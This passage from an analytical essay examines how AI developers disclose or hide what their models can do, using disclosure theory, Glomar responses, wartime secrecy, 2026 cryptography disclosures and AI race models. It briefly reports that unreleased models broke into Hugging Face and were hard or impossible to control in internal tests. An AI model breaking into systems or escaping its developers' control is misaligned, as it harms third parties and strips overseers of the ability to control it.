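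The chance that a frontier developer ran no test probably differs between models. A company that publishes a system card with every release can hardly pretend that it never tested a released model. Outsiders know much less about what it has tested on models it uses only internally, so it can more easily stay silent about them.

### Claims that nobody can check

All these calculations assume that a published score is true. Smith calls this "hard information", which an auditor could certify. Dye (1986) acknowledges in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that his results depend on announcements that managers can verify, and that many other studies consider announcements credible only when costly signals accompany them.

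If nobody could check danger scores, a developer with a score of 90 could announce a 5 as easily as one that had a 5. Outsiders would have to ignore both announcements and keep assuming 50. Announcements would become informative if developers stood to lose enough by lying, perhaps because customers could test the model after release and would leave a company that had misled them. An unchecked claim can also be worth believing when the speaker has no motive to lie. For example, a developer gains little by telling volunteers about a made-up flaw in the volunteers' software.

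A developer can prove that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can prove that the model lacks it. It can show that a model can break into a server by letting an outsider watch the model do so, but a low test score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. Unravelling, the process by which silence comes to look like an admission, starts when the safest developers set themselves apart by proving that they are safe. If they cannot prove it, they may stay silent too, and outsiders then have much less reason to infer that a silent developer is hiding something.

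### Neither confirm nor deny

Government agencies commonly keep a refusal from becoming an admission by saying they will neither confirm nor deny something, and by giving the same answer when they have nothing to hide. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information law, advises public bodies on this response in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*. The guidance quotes a tribunal that saw little point in the response if officials could use it only when they held the information, since using it would then amount to admitting that they did.

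Suppose one in ten of a developer's models can find serious software flaws. If the company denies the ability whenever a model lacks it and otherwise refuses to comment, a refusal raises a listener's estimate that the model has the ability to 100 per cent. If the company also refuses to comment on half of the models that lack it, a refusal raises the estimate to only 18 per cent. The estimate stays at 10 per cent only if the company refuses to comment on every model.

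The ICO describes a case in which someone asked Britain's Ministry of Defence for a list of technologically advanced weapons it might or might not have. The tribunal let the ministry refuse to confirm or deny, partly because even an honest "no" could give a hostile power "reassurance that no counter measures were necessary". An AI developer, by contrast, would be happy for thieves to learn that its model wasn't worth stealing, so a truthful denial does no harm until the company declines to repeat it about its next model.

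This makes the policy hard for a company to keep. Unlike a ministry, it has customers to lose, and each time it stays silent about a harmless model, it gives up a chance to reassure them, while a rival may be advertising its own good results. The ICO recommends that authorities publish a policy explaining in advance when they will refuse to answer. A developer could do the same for, say, all questions about what unreleased models can do to software, but it would have to follow the policy even when the answer would reflect well on it.

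American officials call this a Glomar response, after a ship, though *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2025) dates the wording to at least 1840. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the office that mediates US freedom of information disputes, explains the name. In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted to raise it without the Soviets noticing. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to announce that his company was building a ship to collect minerals from the ocean floor. That ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, began the salvage in June 1974. Burglars then stole papers about the arrangement from Hughes's office, and the story reached the press in February 1975.

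When a journalist asked for records, the CIA replied, "We can neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested". The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* explains that even admitting to having records about the ship would have revealed its connection to the CIA. Unlike the mining story, which was a deception, the reply asserted nothing false. It was still useful after newspapers had the story because, as OGIS notes, a leak does not count as official acknowledgement, so the government could avoid confirming what they had reported.

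The journalist, Harriet Ann Phillippi, sued. An appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had considered secret affidavits without first requiring the CIA to justify its refusal in public as fully as it could. The most famous use of the response ended after about two years, in May 1977, when the new Carter administration dropped the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role, according to the D.C. Circuit's later ruling in the case, *Phillippi v. CIA*.

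People guessed at the details they were not given. Bennett (2024) recounts that some news outlets reported the recovery of nuclear-tipped torpedoes and a code journal, while the *Washington Post* reported that the ship had raised the entire submarine. In a 1981 freedom of information case, judges wondered whether the ship had "some still-secret third function". A developer that refuses to discuss a model may avoid confirming what the model can do but leave the public believing it can do far more.

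### The missing fission papers

During the Second World War, secrecy about nuclear physics became a clue to the atomic bomb. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. After Germany invaded, he joined the army but kept looking for new research on uranium. Foreign journals had regularly carried articles on fission before the war, but by Linda Hall Library's account, he found none from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years.

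Flyorov concluded that governments had classified the work because they were trying to build a bomb, and he wrote to several scientists and officials, including Stalin. His inference was strong because the missing articles were a contrast, the kind of indicator that military planners consider most reliable, and he knew the field well enough to rule out the possibility that physicists had lost interest.

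The effect of his letters is less clear. The biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* cites Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science, who recalled that they were an essential factor in the Soviet decision to start a weapons programme. But according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter addressed to him. The government also had other evidence. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) states that Soviet intelligence began receiving secret reports about foreign bomb work in autumn 1941, a year before the government ordered uranium research to resume.

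Physicists could infer from the missing papers that someone was probably working on a bomb, but not how far anyone had got. Flyorov suspected Germany as well as the Allies. Germany did have a project, but it began to stall in 1942. Soviet physicists also couldn't learn how to build anything from the gap in the journals. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that stolen information, which did contain technical detail, saved the Soviet project about a year.

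If a laboratory's researchers had published steadily on automated hacking and suddenly stopped, a rival AI company could similarly infer that they had found something worth hiding. The rival could not learn their method from the silence, but it might start its own programme, a reaction studied in models of technological races. The laboratory could make the change less noticeable by limiting publication from the start, before it had anything to hide. The physicists of 1940 could not do this because they had already been publishing on fission for a year.

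### What unreleased models reveal

AI developers are more open about their unreleased models than the Allies were about their bomb. They often publish results and credit them to an internal model that outsiders cannot use. Mills (2026) gives several examples in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

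These indicators are evidence of different things. A correct proof is hard evidence that the model, perhaps with expert guidance, can solve very difficult mathematical problems, because outsiders can check it without having access to the model or trusting the company. Outsiders who conclude from the proof that the model can also break into a hospital's servers are guessing that the two abilities improve together. The Hugging Face break-in is more direct evidence about hacking, though it doesn't show how reliably other models could do the same.

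Mills also drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Outsiders cannot check these statements the way they can check a proof. The number of sources makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story, and leakers may lose their jobs. But anonymity protects a source who exaggerates, and some of the sources wanted companies to stop training new models, which gave them a reason to emphasise the danger.

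Neither company disputed in its published reply that stronger models existed. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. These replies confirm less than the leak did, but the delay also suggests that the model was capable, since a company would be unlikely to strengthen its security for a model that nobody would want to steal.

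The most revealing detail in the report may be that the problems appeared in internal tests. In Dye's model, a developer can hide a bad result because outsiders think it may have no result to disclose. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that these companies never tested their internal models might now put it at 10 per cent or lower. If the companies were trying to look safe, the cut-off above which they stay silent would rise from 59 to at least 76. Their silence about particular results should therefore worry outsiders more than it did before the report.

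### When silence stops working

Leaking indicators put the most pressure on a developer when outsiders can see that something is happening but not what it is. The CIA could not hide an enormous, one-of-a-kind ship, so it invented a reason for building it. A developer that suddenly sends out many flaw reports faces a similar problem, because a false explanation such as "a routine code audit" may seem less suspicious than silence.

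Dye's model suggests that a company would be more tempted to say falsely, "We haven't tested the model for that." Outsiders would again group the company with developers that have nothing to disclose, and they would find the claim hard to disprove. The statement may also seem modest to the speaker because it doesn't claim that the model is safe. But it is a lie if testers have already run the test. "We haven't completed our evaluation" would be a half-truth if the completed part contained the alarming result.

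Publishing a success can create the same temptation. Suppose a company announces that an unreleased model has produced an important proof, and reporters ask whether the model can also find software flaws. The company could decline to answer, but the announcement has already made people curious about the model. Calling it a specialised mathematics model would discourage the question, but would be false if the model were equally good at hacking. A company that wants to publicise the proof and keep the model's other abilities secret should decide before announcing the proof what it will say about those abilities.

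Leaks make lying more tempting but riskier, because employees willing to describe a model to a reporter can also expose a false statement about it. The temptation is probably greatest when the signs are public but only a few people know what caused them. The CIA's cover story about mining worked until burglars found the paperwork. A developer's false story could be exposed by its testers, its security staff or anyone who later received the flaw reports and compared their dates with the company's public statements.

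## The cryptography disclosures of November and December 2026

By late 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reason to keep this dangerous capability quiet, and they told the US government before telling the public. Over about three weeks, the companies, several federal agencies and a panel of outside cryptographers issued statements about AI and encryption, most of them incomplete. The episode tests whether outsiders can distinguish concealment from misdirection.

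Cryptography protects bank logins, software updates and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Much of this protection now relies on RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and on elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Several depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

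### How two findings became one rumour

On 16 November Anthropic privately gave several outside cryptographers a set of results about lattices. The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts from institutions including MIT, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, according to *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026).

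In what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maintainers privately, gives them time to prepare a fix, and publishes once users can install it. A mathematical result has no maintainer, so Anthropic instead went to people who could check the work and judge how alarming it was.

People soon learned that there was a secret, but not what it was. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some new algorithms would break cryptography in use. By 25 November the rumour was that OpenAI or Anthropic had a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported that Aaronson had qualified the claim, and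 found no public confirmation of it. Zvi (2026) points out in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that much of the early talk looks in hindsight like a misreading of Aaronson.

Over the following weekend an Anthropic engineer shared a link to an empty web page where CIRG had yet to publish a statement. Elon Musk said he too had heard that a lab might have cracked RSA, and on Monday 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing the claim. The page suggested that something had happened, since eminent cryptographers are unlikely to prepare a joint statement about nothing. But outsiders could not tell from it what had happened, and they assumed the most frightening possibility.

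Another leak came from Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers who knew about the lattice work. He posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Nobody can work backwards from it to the text, but anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) recounts that Michael DeBono then used two AI models, one of them Anthropic's own, to try plausible titles until one matched. This exposed the title, although Hoskinson had said nothing false and had not revealed it directly.

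Aaronson's own conduct is a useful comparison. He had answered readers' questions because he refused to lie, and people on social media called him irresponsible for it. On 30 November he wrote that the lattice result was no imminent danger to current encryption, and that he had no specific information about anything worse, only rumours he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss. This was an accurate account of what he knew, and it kept the lattice result separate from the rumours when most people were conflating them.

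He also asked why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began. The company may have wanted the reviewers to finish first, but as long as the harmless result stayed secret, nobody outside could tell which rumours it explained.

### The lattice results

The most prominent result Anthropic published on 30 November was a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regularities make encryption more efficient but may help an attacker. Two NIST standards use these lattices: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures.

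CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day and explains why the attack matters in theory but not yet in practice. A structured lattice has *k* components, each of size *n*. If *k* stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so increasing *n* adds much less security than they thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing *k*. At those sizes, even against the weakest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it much less practical than other attacks that were already infeasible.

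CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It also asked AI labs to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted them and how much effort they had spent on each.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's shorter summary of its results, which said that they "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", though they lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. Nobody has given a reason to doubt this description of the lattice results, but two days later it became clear that the companies had found other things.

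### Two warnings on one day

On Wednesday 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The agency wrote that these discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

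The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They also acknowledged the companies' discoveries, but judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

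Both statements can be true. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt once they can. This puts a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years at risk from an attack that becomes practical in five, but not a password that someone changes next month. The operators of classified networks could therefore face a significant threat while most people faced no immediate one. Ruling out an "immediate and widespread" threat also leaves open one that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but a few years away. The agencies did not explain these distinctions.

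Later that day, eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and mentions no discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it with Apple, Amazon and others, so they appeared only to be supporting a warning that their own findings had prompted.

NIST followed on 3 December, saying it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) observes that NIST named no algorithms and that its expression of confidence seemed to concern the published lattice work, not the private disclosures.

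### What the companies revealed on 5 December

On Saturday 5 December the two companies released a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and that the NSA's notice of 2 December had referred to these discoveries. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

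The last item is probably the best evidence in the statement, because outsiders can observe it even though they can't check a description of a secret weakness. Two companies are taking on an expensive project years ahead of schedule, which they would hardly do if the weakness had no practical importance.

The companies said they were withholding their methods and exact discovery timelines, and that they had restricted access to the findings. They also left out which algorithms were weak, how much easier an attack had become, and whether it would need a quantum computer, without saying so. A careful reader would notice these gaps, but someone skimming for the name of an algorithm might conclude that no weak algorithm had been identified yet.

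The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", which is more soothing than informative, because it is true of every weakness in mathematics. The danger comes from somebody knowing about a weakness, and that knowledge was new, at least outside the intelligence agencies.

The table classifies the main statements of the week.

| Date | Statement | Left out | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
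| 30 November | Anthropic on its lattice results | Any other findings it had | Open about the lattices; possibly a half-truth about encryption in general |
| 2 December | The NSA's notice | Companies, algorithms, severity | Marked withholding, with no reason given |
| 2 December | The three agencies' statement | Companies, algorithms, severity | Marked withholding, with no reason given |
| 2 December | The eight companies' endorsement | That two signatories had made the discoveries | Silence |
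| 3 December | NIST's statement | Whether the private findings weaken current standards | Silence |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI's statement | Methods, dates, algorithms, severity | Marked withholding for methods and dates, silence on the rest |

Nobody has shown any of these statements to be false, but that is weaker evidence for them than it might be, because the people able to contradict them have largely kept quiet. Soghoian understands that those who know about the private findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. By contrast, anyone can read the papers on the lattice results and an outside assessment.

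### Did the 30 November statement mislead?

Anthropic's sentence about "today's security systems" is the hardest to classify. For a week, people had been asking whether an AI lab had broken the encryption they used. The company then published a result, assured people that it had no practical consequences for current systems, and mentioned nothing else.

Some readers took this as the answer to the larger question. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, summarised the company's position as being that "there is no real-world risk to today's security", which broadens a claim about some papers into a claim about security in general. On 2 December Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, wrote that the earlier viral rumours had "proved overblown", while noting that the NSA's request pointed to further breakthroughs.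 Even Nadim Kobeissi, a well-informed cryptographer who had obtained the lattice result before publication, added to the confusion. He announced that it did not concern RSA and called that rumour "silly", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*. He was right about the paper he had, but he could not learn from it what else the labs had found.

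Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The sentence was about the lattice results, and a company that publishes one finding isn't vouching for everything else it knows. Without the reassurance, organisations might have stopped adopting ML-KEM and stayed longer with systems that are easier to break. Any hint of further findings would have confirmed the worst rumours two days before the government had guidance ready. Most people concluded that nobody was about to empty their bank accounts, and they seem to have been right.

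However, the belief that today's cryptography was untouched was wrong. Anthropic very probably knew this on 30 November, though it has withheld the timeline that would settle the question. The companies say they made the discoveries over recent months and reported them promptly. By 2 December, the government had assessed the discoveries in consultation with the companies, and the NSA had written detailed guidance. All of that is hard to fit into two days. But outsiders don't know whether Anthropic's researchers had confirmed their finding by 30 November, whether the people who drafted the sentence knew about it, or whether officials had asked the company to say nothing.

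If the company did know, the sentence had the effect of a half-truth, because readers who knew of the other findings would have understood it differently. Calling it deception would require evidence that someone meant it to quiet the other rumour, and no such evidence is public. Withholding the dates protects the company as well as the public, because the dates would settle whether the company misled anyone.

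Anthropic could have avoided the problem without revealing a secret by limiting its statement to ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The statement would have been just as useful to engineers and much harder to mistake for a general assurance of safety. CIRG wrote that the attack fell far short of compromising the current NIST standards, and it offered no general reassurance about the systems people were already using. Narrowing the statement was also better than adding "we are not commenting on other research", which would have been honest but, in that week, would have come close to admitting that such research existed.

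### Who could act on the warnings

The statements left the people responsible for encrypted systems with contradictory advice. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". He advised people to assume it concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

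The NSA's advice and Prince's differed on RSA. The NSA told operators to remove several methods that it does not approve for national security systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use, but it did not claim that anyone had broken them. For systems that could not upgrade yet, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. A hospital that relies on elliptic curves could follow this advice and switch to RSA for a year or two. If it followed Prince's advice instead, it would consider RSA equally suspect and might see no point in switching. If the weak algorithm had been named, the hospital would have known which advice to follow.

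Investors had the same difficulty. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Its price closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day before the NSA's notice, and had fallen to about $43,300 when the companies issued their statement on 5 December. The Rupture Brief, citing *Bitcoin Magazine*, reports that the price rose to nearly $44,700 within three minutes and was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon. The earlier fall of more than a quarter may have had several causes, but the jump within three minutes shows that traders were reacting to the statement. They may have sold again once they noticed that it did not mention elliptic curves.

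By Saturday officials were trying to calm people down. A US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that "the world is not ending" and that nobody was draining bank accounts. Nothing suggests that anyone in Washington meant to confuse people, but for a few days American network operators were in much the same position as the German commanders before the invasion of Sicily.

Soghoian worries most that panic will lead to a rushed migration, which can take important systems down. He compares the coming upgrade to the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. For a hospital, the risk of breaking something by hurrying is as real as the risk of waiting, and the hospital needs to know how serious the weakness is to weigh the two.

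### What the secrecy protected

The case for withholding the methods is strong. A capable intelligence service could use a description of the attack to exploit the weakness long before most organisations had moved to new standards. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Nobody can patch a mathematical weakness quickly, so an ordinary disclosure period of a few months would end while nearly everyone was still exposed.

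Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to defend, because the public advice already reveals much of the answer. The companies recommend post-quantum standards as the remedy, and those standards replace RSA and elliptic curves, so the weakness almost certainly lies in one of the two. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used curve of this kind, was broken. He cautioned that cryptographers may call a system broken when an attack takes less work than expected, even if it would still take too long to be practical.

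Valsorda and Schneier could be wrong, and a hostile agency would prefer confirmation to a good guess. Still, a foreign codebreaker can follow Valsorda's reasoning, which a hospital's IT manager usually can't, so keeping the name secret hides it from defenders more effectively than from attackers. The companies could have reduced the defenders' disadvantage without describing a method by stating whether the attack needs a quantum computer and roughly how far it is from being practical.

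Anthropic's usual openness makes such clues easier to interpret. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company named both because neither attack affected any system in use. If labs also did as CIRG asks and listed every system that had resisted their models, omitting one would effectively reveal that a model had found an attack on it. Cryptographers need those lists to decide what to trust, so the labs would have to publish them on a fixed schedule, with delays long enough that a single omission revealed little.

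Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had proposed a rule for such cases before any of the official statements appeared. Tangermann quotes his view that a company with a practical attack should disclose that the algorithm exists, withhold the details, and allow a grace period for everyone to migrate. The statement of 5 December comes fairly close to this, but the companies set a deadline only for themselves and not for everyone else.

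How long the grace period can last depends on when somebody else finds the same weakness. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, although it isn't public whether they found the same ones. The companies also pointed out that there are research labs outside the United States. The weaknesses may therefore not stay secret for long, which strengthens the case for warning people early and weakens the case for withholding a name until 2030.

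The companies first reported the weaknesses to the US government, which includes the NSA, an agency whose job is partly to break codes. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had been exploiting them, and acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could say. He argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind cryptography. The government did issue a public warning in this case, which counts against the worst version of his suspicion. But it had its own interests at stake when it advised on what to disclose, and foreign operators who depend on the same cryptography had no comparable say.

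The companies could at least have made their withheld timeline checkable later. Using Hoskinson's method, each company could add random characters to a dated internal report, making the text too long and random to guess, and publish the hash of the result. It could then release the full text once the danger had passed, and readers could check that it hadn't changed since the hash was published. This can't establish what Anthropic knew on 30 November, because the hash would have had to be published by then.

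By 6 December neither the companies nor the government had identified the weak algorithms, and officials had not made clear whether the discoveries break them or only reduce confidence in them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). NIST's new timetable for retiring older standards may indirectly reveal which algorithms are weak. If it retires one much sooner than the rest, people will infer that the discoveries affect that algorithm.

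## What developers may hide from rivals, and whether they may mislead them

Anthropic and OpenAI issued their December statement together, but they still compete, and each hides most of its work from the other. Few people object to this secrecy, but misleading a rival is harder to defend.

### Code, weights and copied answers

A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. Anthropic lost many of them in March 2026, when it accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the file exposed the tool's full architecture, unreleased features, and internal data on model performance. Anthropic had hidden all of this simply by not publishing it. Outsiders lost nothing by not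 knowing about upcoming features, but they can lose something when performance data is hidden, because a commercially valuable test result may also show that a model is dangerous.

Hiding a model's weights is easier to justify. A thief who had them could use the model without the developer's monitoring, and a regulator does not need a copy to learn what the model does. When Anthropic acknowledged delaying a model's training for security reasons, it disclosed that it had something to protect without disclosing how it would do so.

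Rivals can also copy a model without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In distillation, a company trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can do it by posing as a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

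In this case, Anthropic had withheld Claude's reasoning traces, the steps the model works through before it answers. Anthropic reported that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct them. Operations security has a limit here, because a developer can hide its code and weights, but a rival can learn something about the model from every answer the developer sells.

The companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in them. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, including one of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. In September three American agencies repeated the charge against six Chinese companies. China's embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

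Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so copying spreads dangerous capabilities as well as costing the company money. If that is right, the company's commercial interest and the public interest both favour keeping reasoning traces secret. The two interests can easily conflict in other cases. For example, a result that would frighten customers is also commercially sensitive, and a company could plausibly call it a trade secret.

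### What rivals' knowledge does to a race

Secrecy between developers might also make everyone safer by keeping them from racing each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this could work.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

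A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by cutting more corners.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know everything about each other. The leader will choose a level of safety equal to its lead. If it is ahead by 0.2, it will choose a safety level of only 0.2 and run an 80 per cent risk of disaster, because if it chose a higher level, a rival that took no precautions could overtake it. If it is ahead by 1 or more, it can choose complete safety.

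If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams. A team with a capability of 0.5 suspects that it is behind and chooses a safety level of just 0.25, while a team with a capability of 2 takes every precaution. If nobody knows even their own capability, both teams choose the same level. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams:

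| Importance of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. Once they do, publishing those capabilities increases the risk if enmity is high and capability counts for a lot. If capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows, but if they are public, the top two teams only need to be close. In the last row, where enmity is low and recklessness helps a team win, publishing is safer than keeping capabilities private.

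Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that the highest score does not always win a real race. Research involves luck, and the weaker team sometimes gets there first. They therefore make the chance of winning depend on the gap between the two scores, multiplied by a number *m* that they call decisiveness:

chance that team 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × gap))

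Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A team with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 99 per cent if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

This change can reverse the main lesson about secrecy. In one worked example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains a team little, so even close rivals who can see each other's capability become more careful. Rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to compete. Knowing nobody's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but a developer can't return to that state after testing its own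 system.

They also limit the race to two competitors, which they treat as states, whereas Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams. In an extension, the loser can also cause harm, and the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows. That extension seems closer to how AI developers work. Unreleased models have already broken into another company's systems, so a laboratory can cause harm without winning the race.

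Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with history. The Soviet Union publicly launched its Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The United States saw that it was only slightly behind and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and avoided a race with its rivals. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen with it in mind, and each has other plausible explanations. For example, South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb in response even if they had known about its weapon.

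Nobody has measured *m* for AI. It seems to be fairly low, because a company that can start copying a new model from its outputs within a day of release will not stay far behind. If AI systems came to do most AI research, a small lead might grow too quickly for anyone to catch up, and *m* would be high. A developer that cites these race models to justify secrecy is therefore also assuming that small leads decide the race. The race models concern what competitors know, so they don't justify withholding information from a regulator, which isn't racing.

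### When showing strength pays

Developers don't always want to hide their abilities from rivals. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) starts with the doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which deters nobody because the Soviets switch it on before telling anyone about it. Real states have the same problem with secret weapons, since concealing one leaves the adversary "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", as *Conceal or Reveal* puts it. But if a state reveals the weapon, the adversary may find a countermeasure.

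Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. This makes sense because a state loses less to a countermeasure if it has another way of doing the same job, and if the adversary has no countermeasure, the state can impress it without losing the use of the capability.

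By this reasoning, whether an AI developer would reveal a secret depends on the kind of secret. Rivals would naturally copy a new training method, so a developer would reveal one only if it had better ones in reserve. It can instead publish a result and keep the method secret, as both companies have done with mathematical proofs. Publishing the result might persuade a small company to specialise in something else, but a company only slightly behind would probably speed up.

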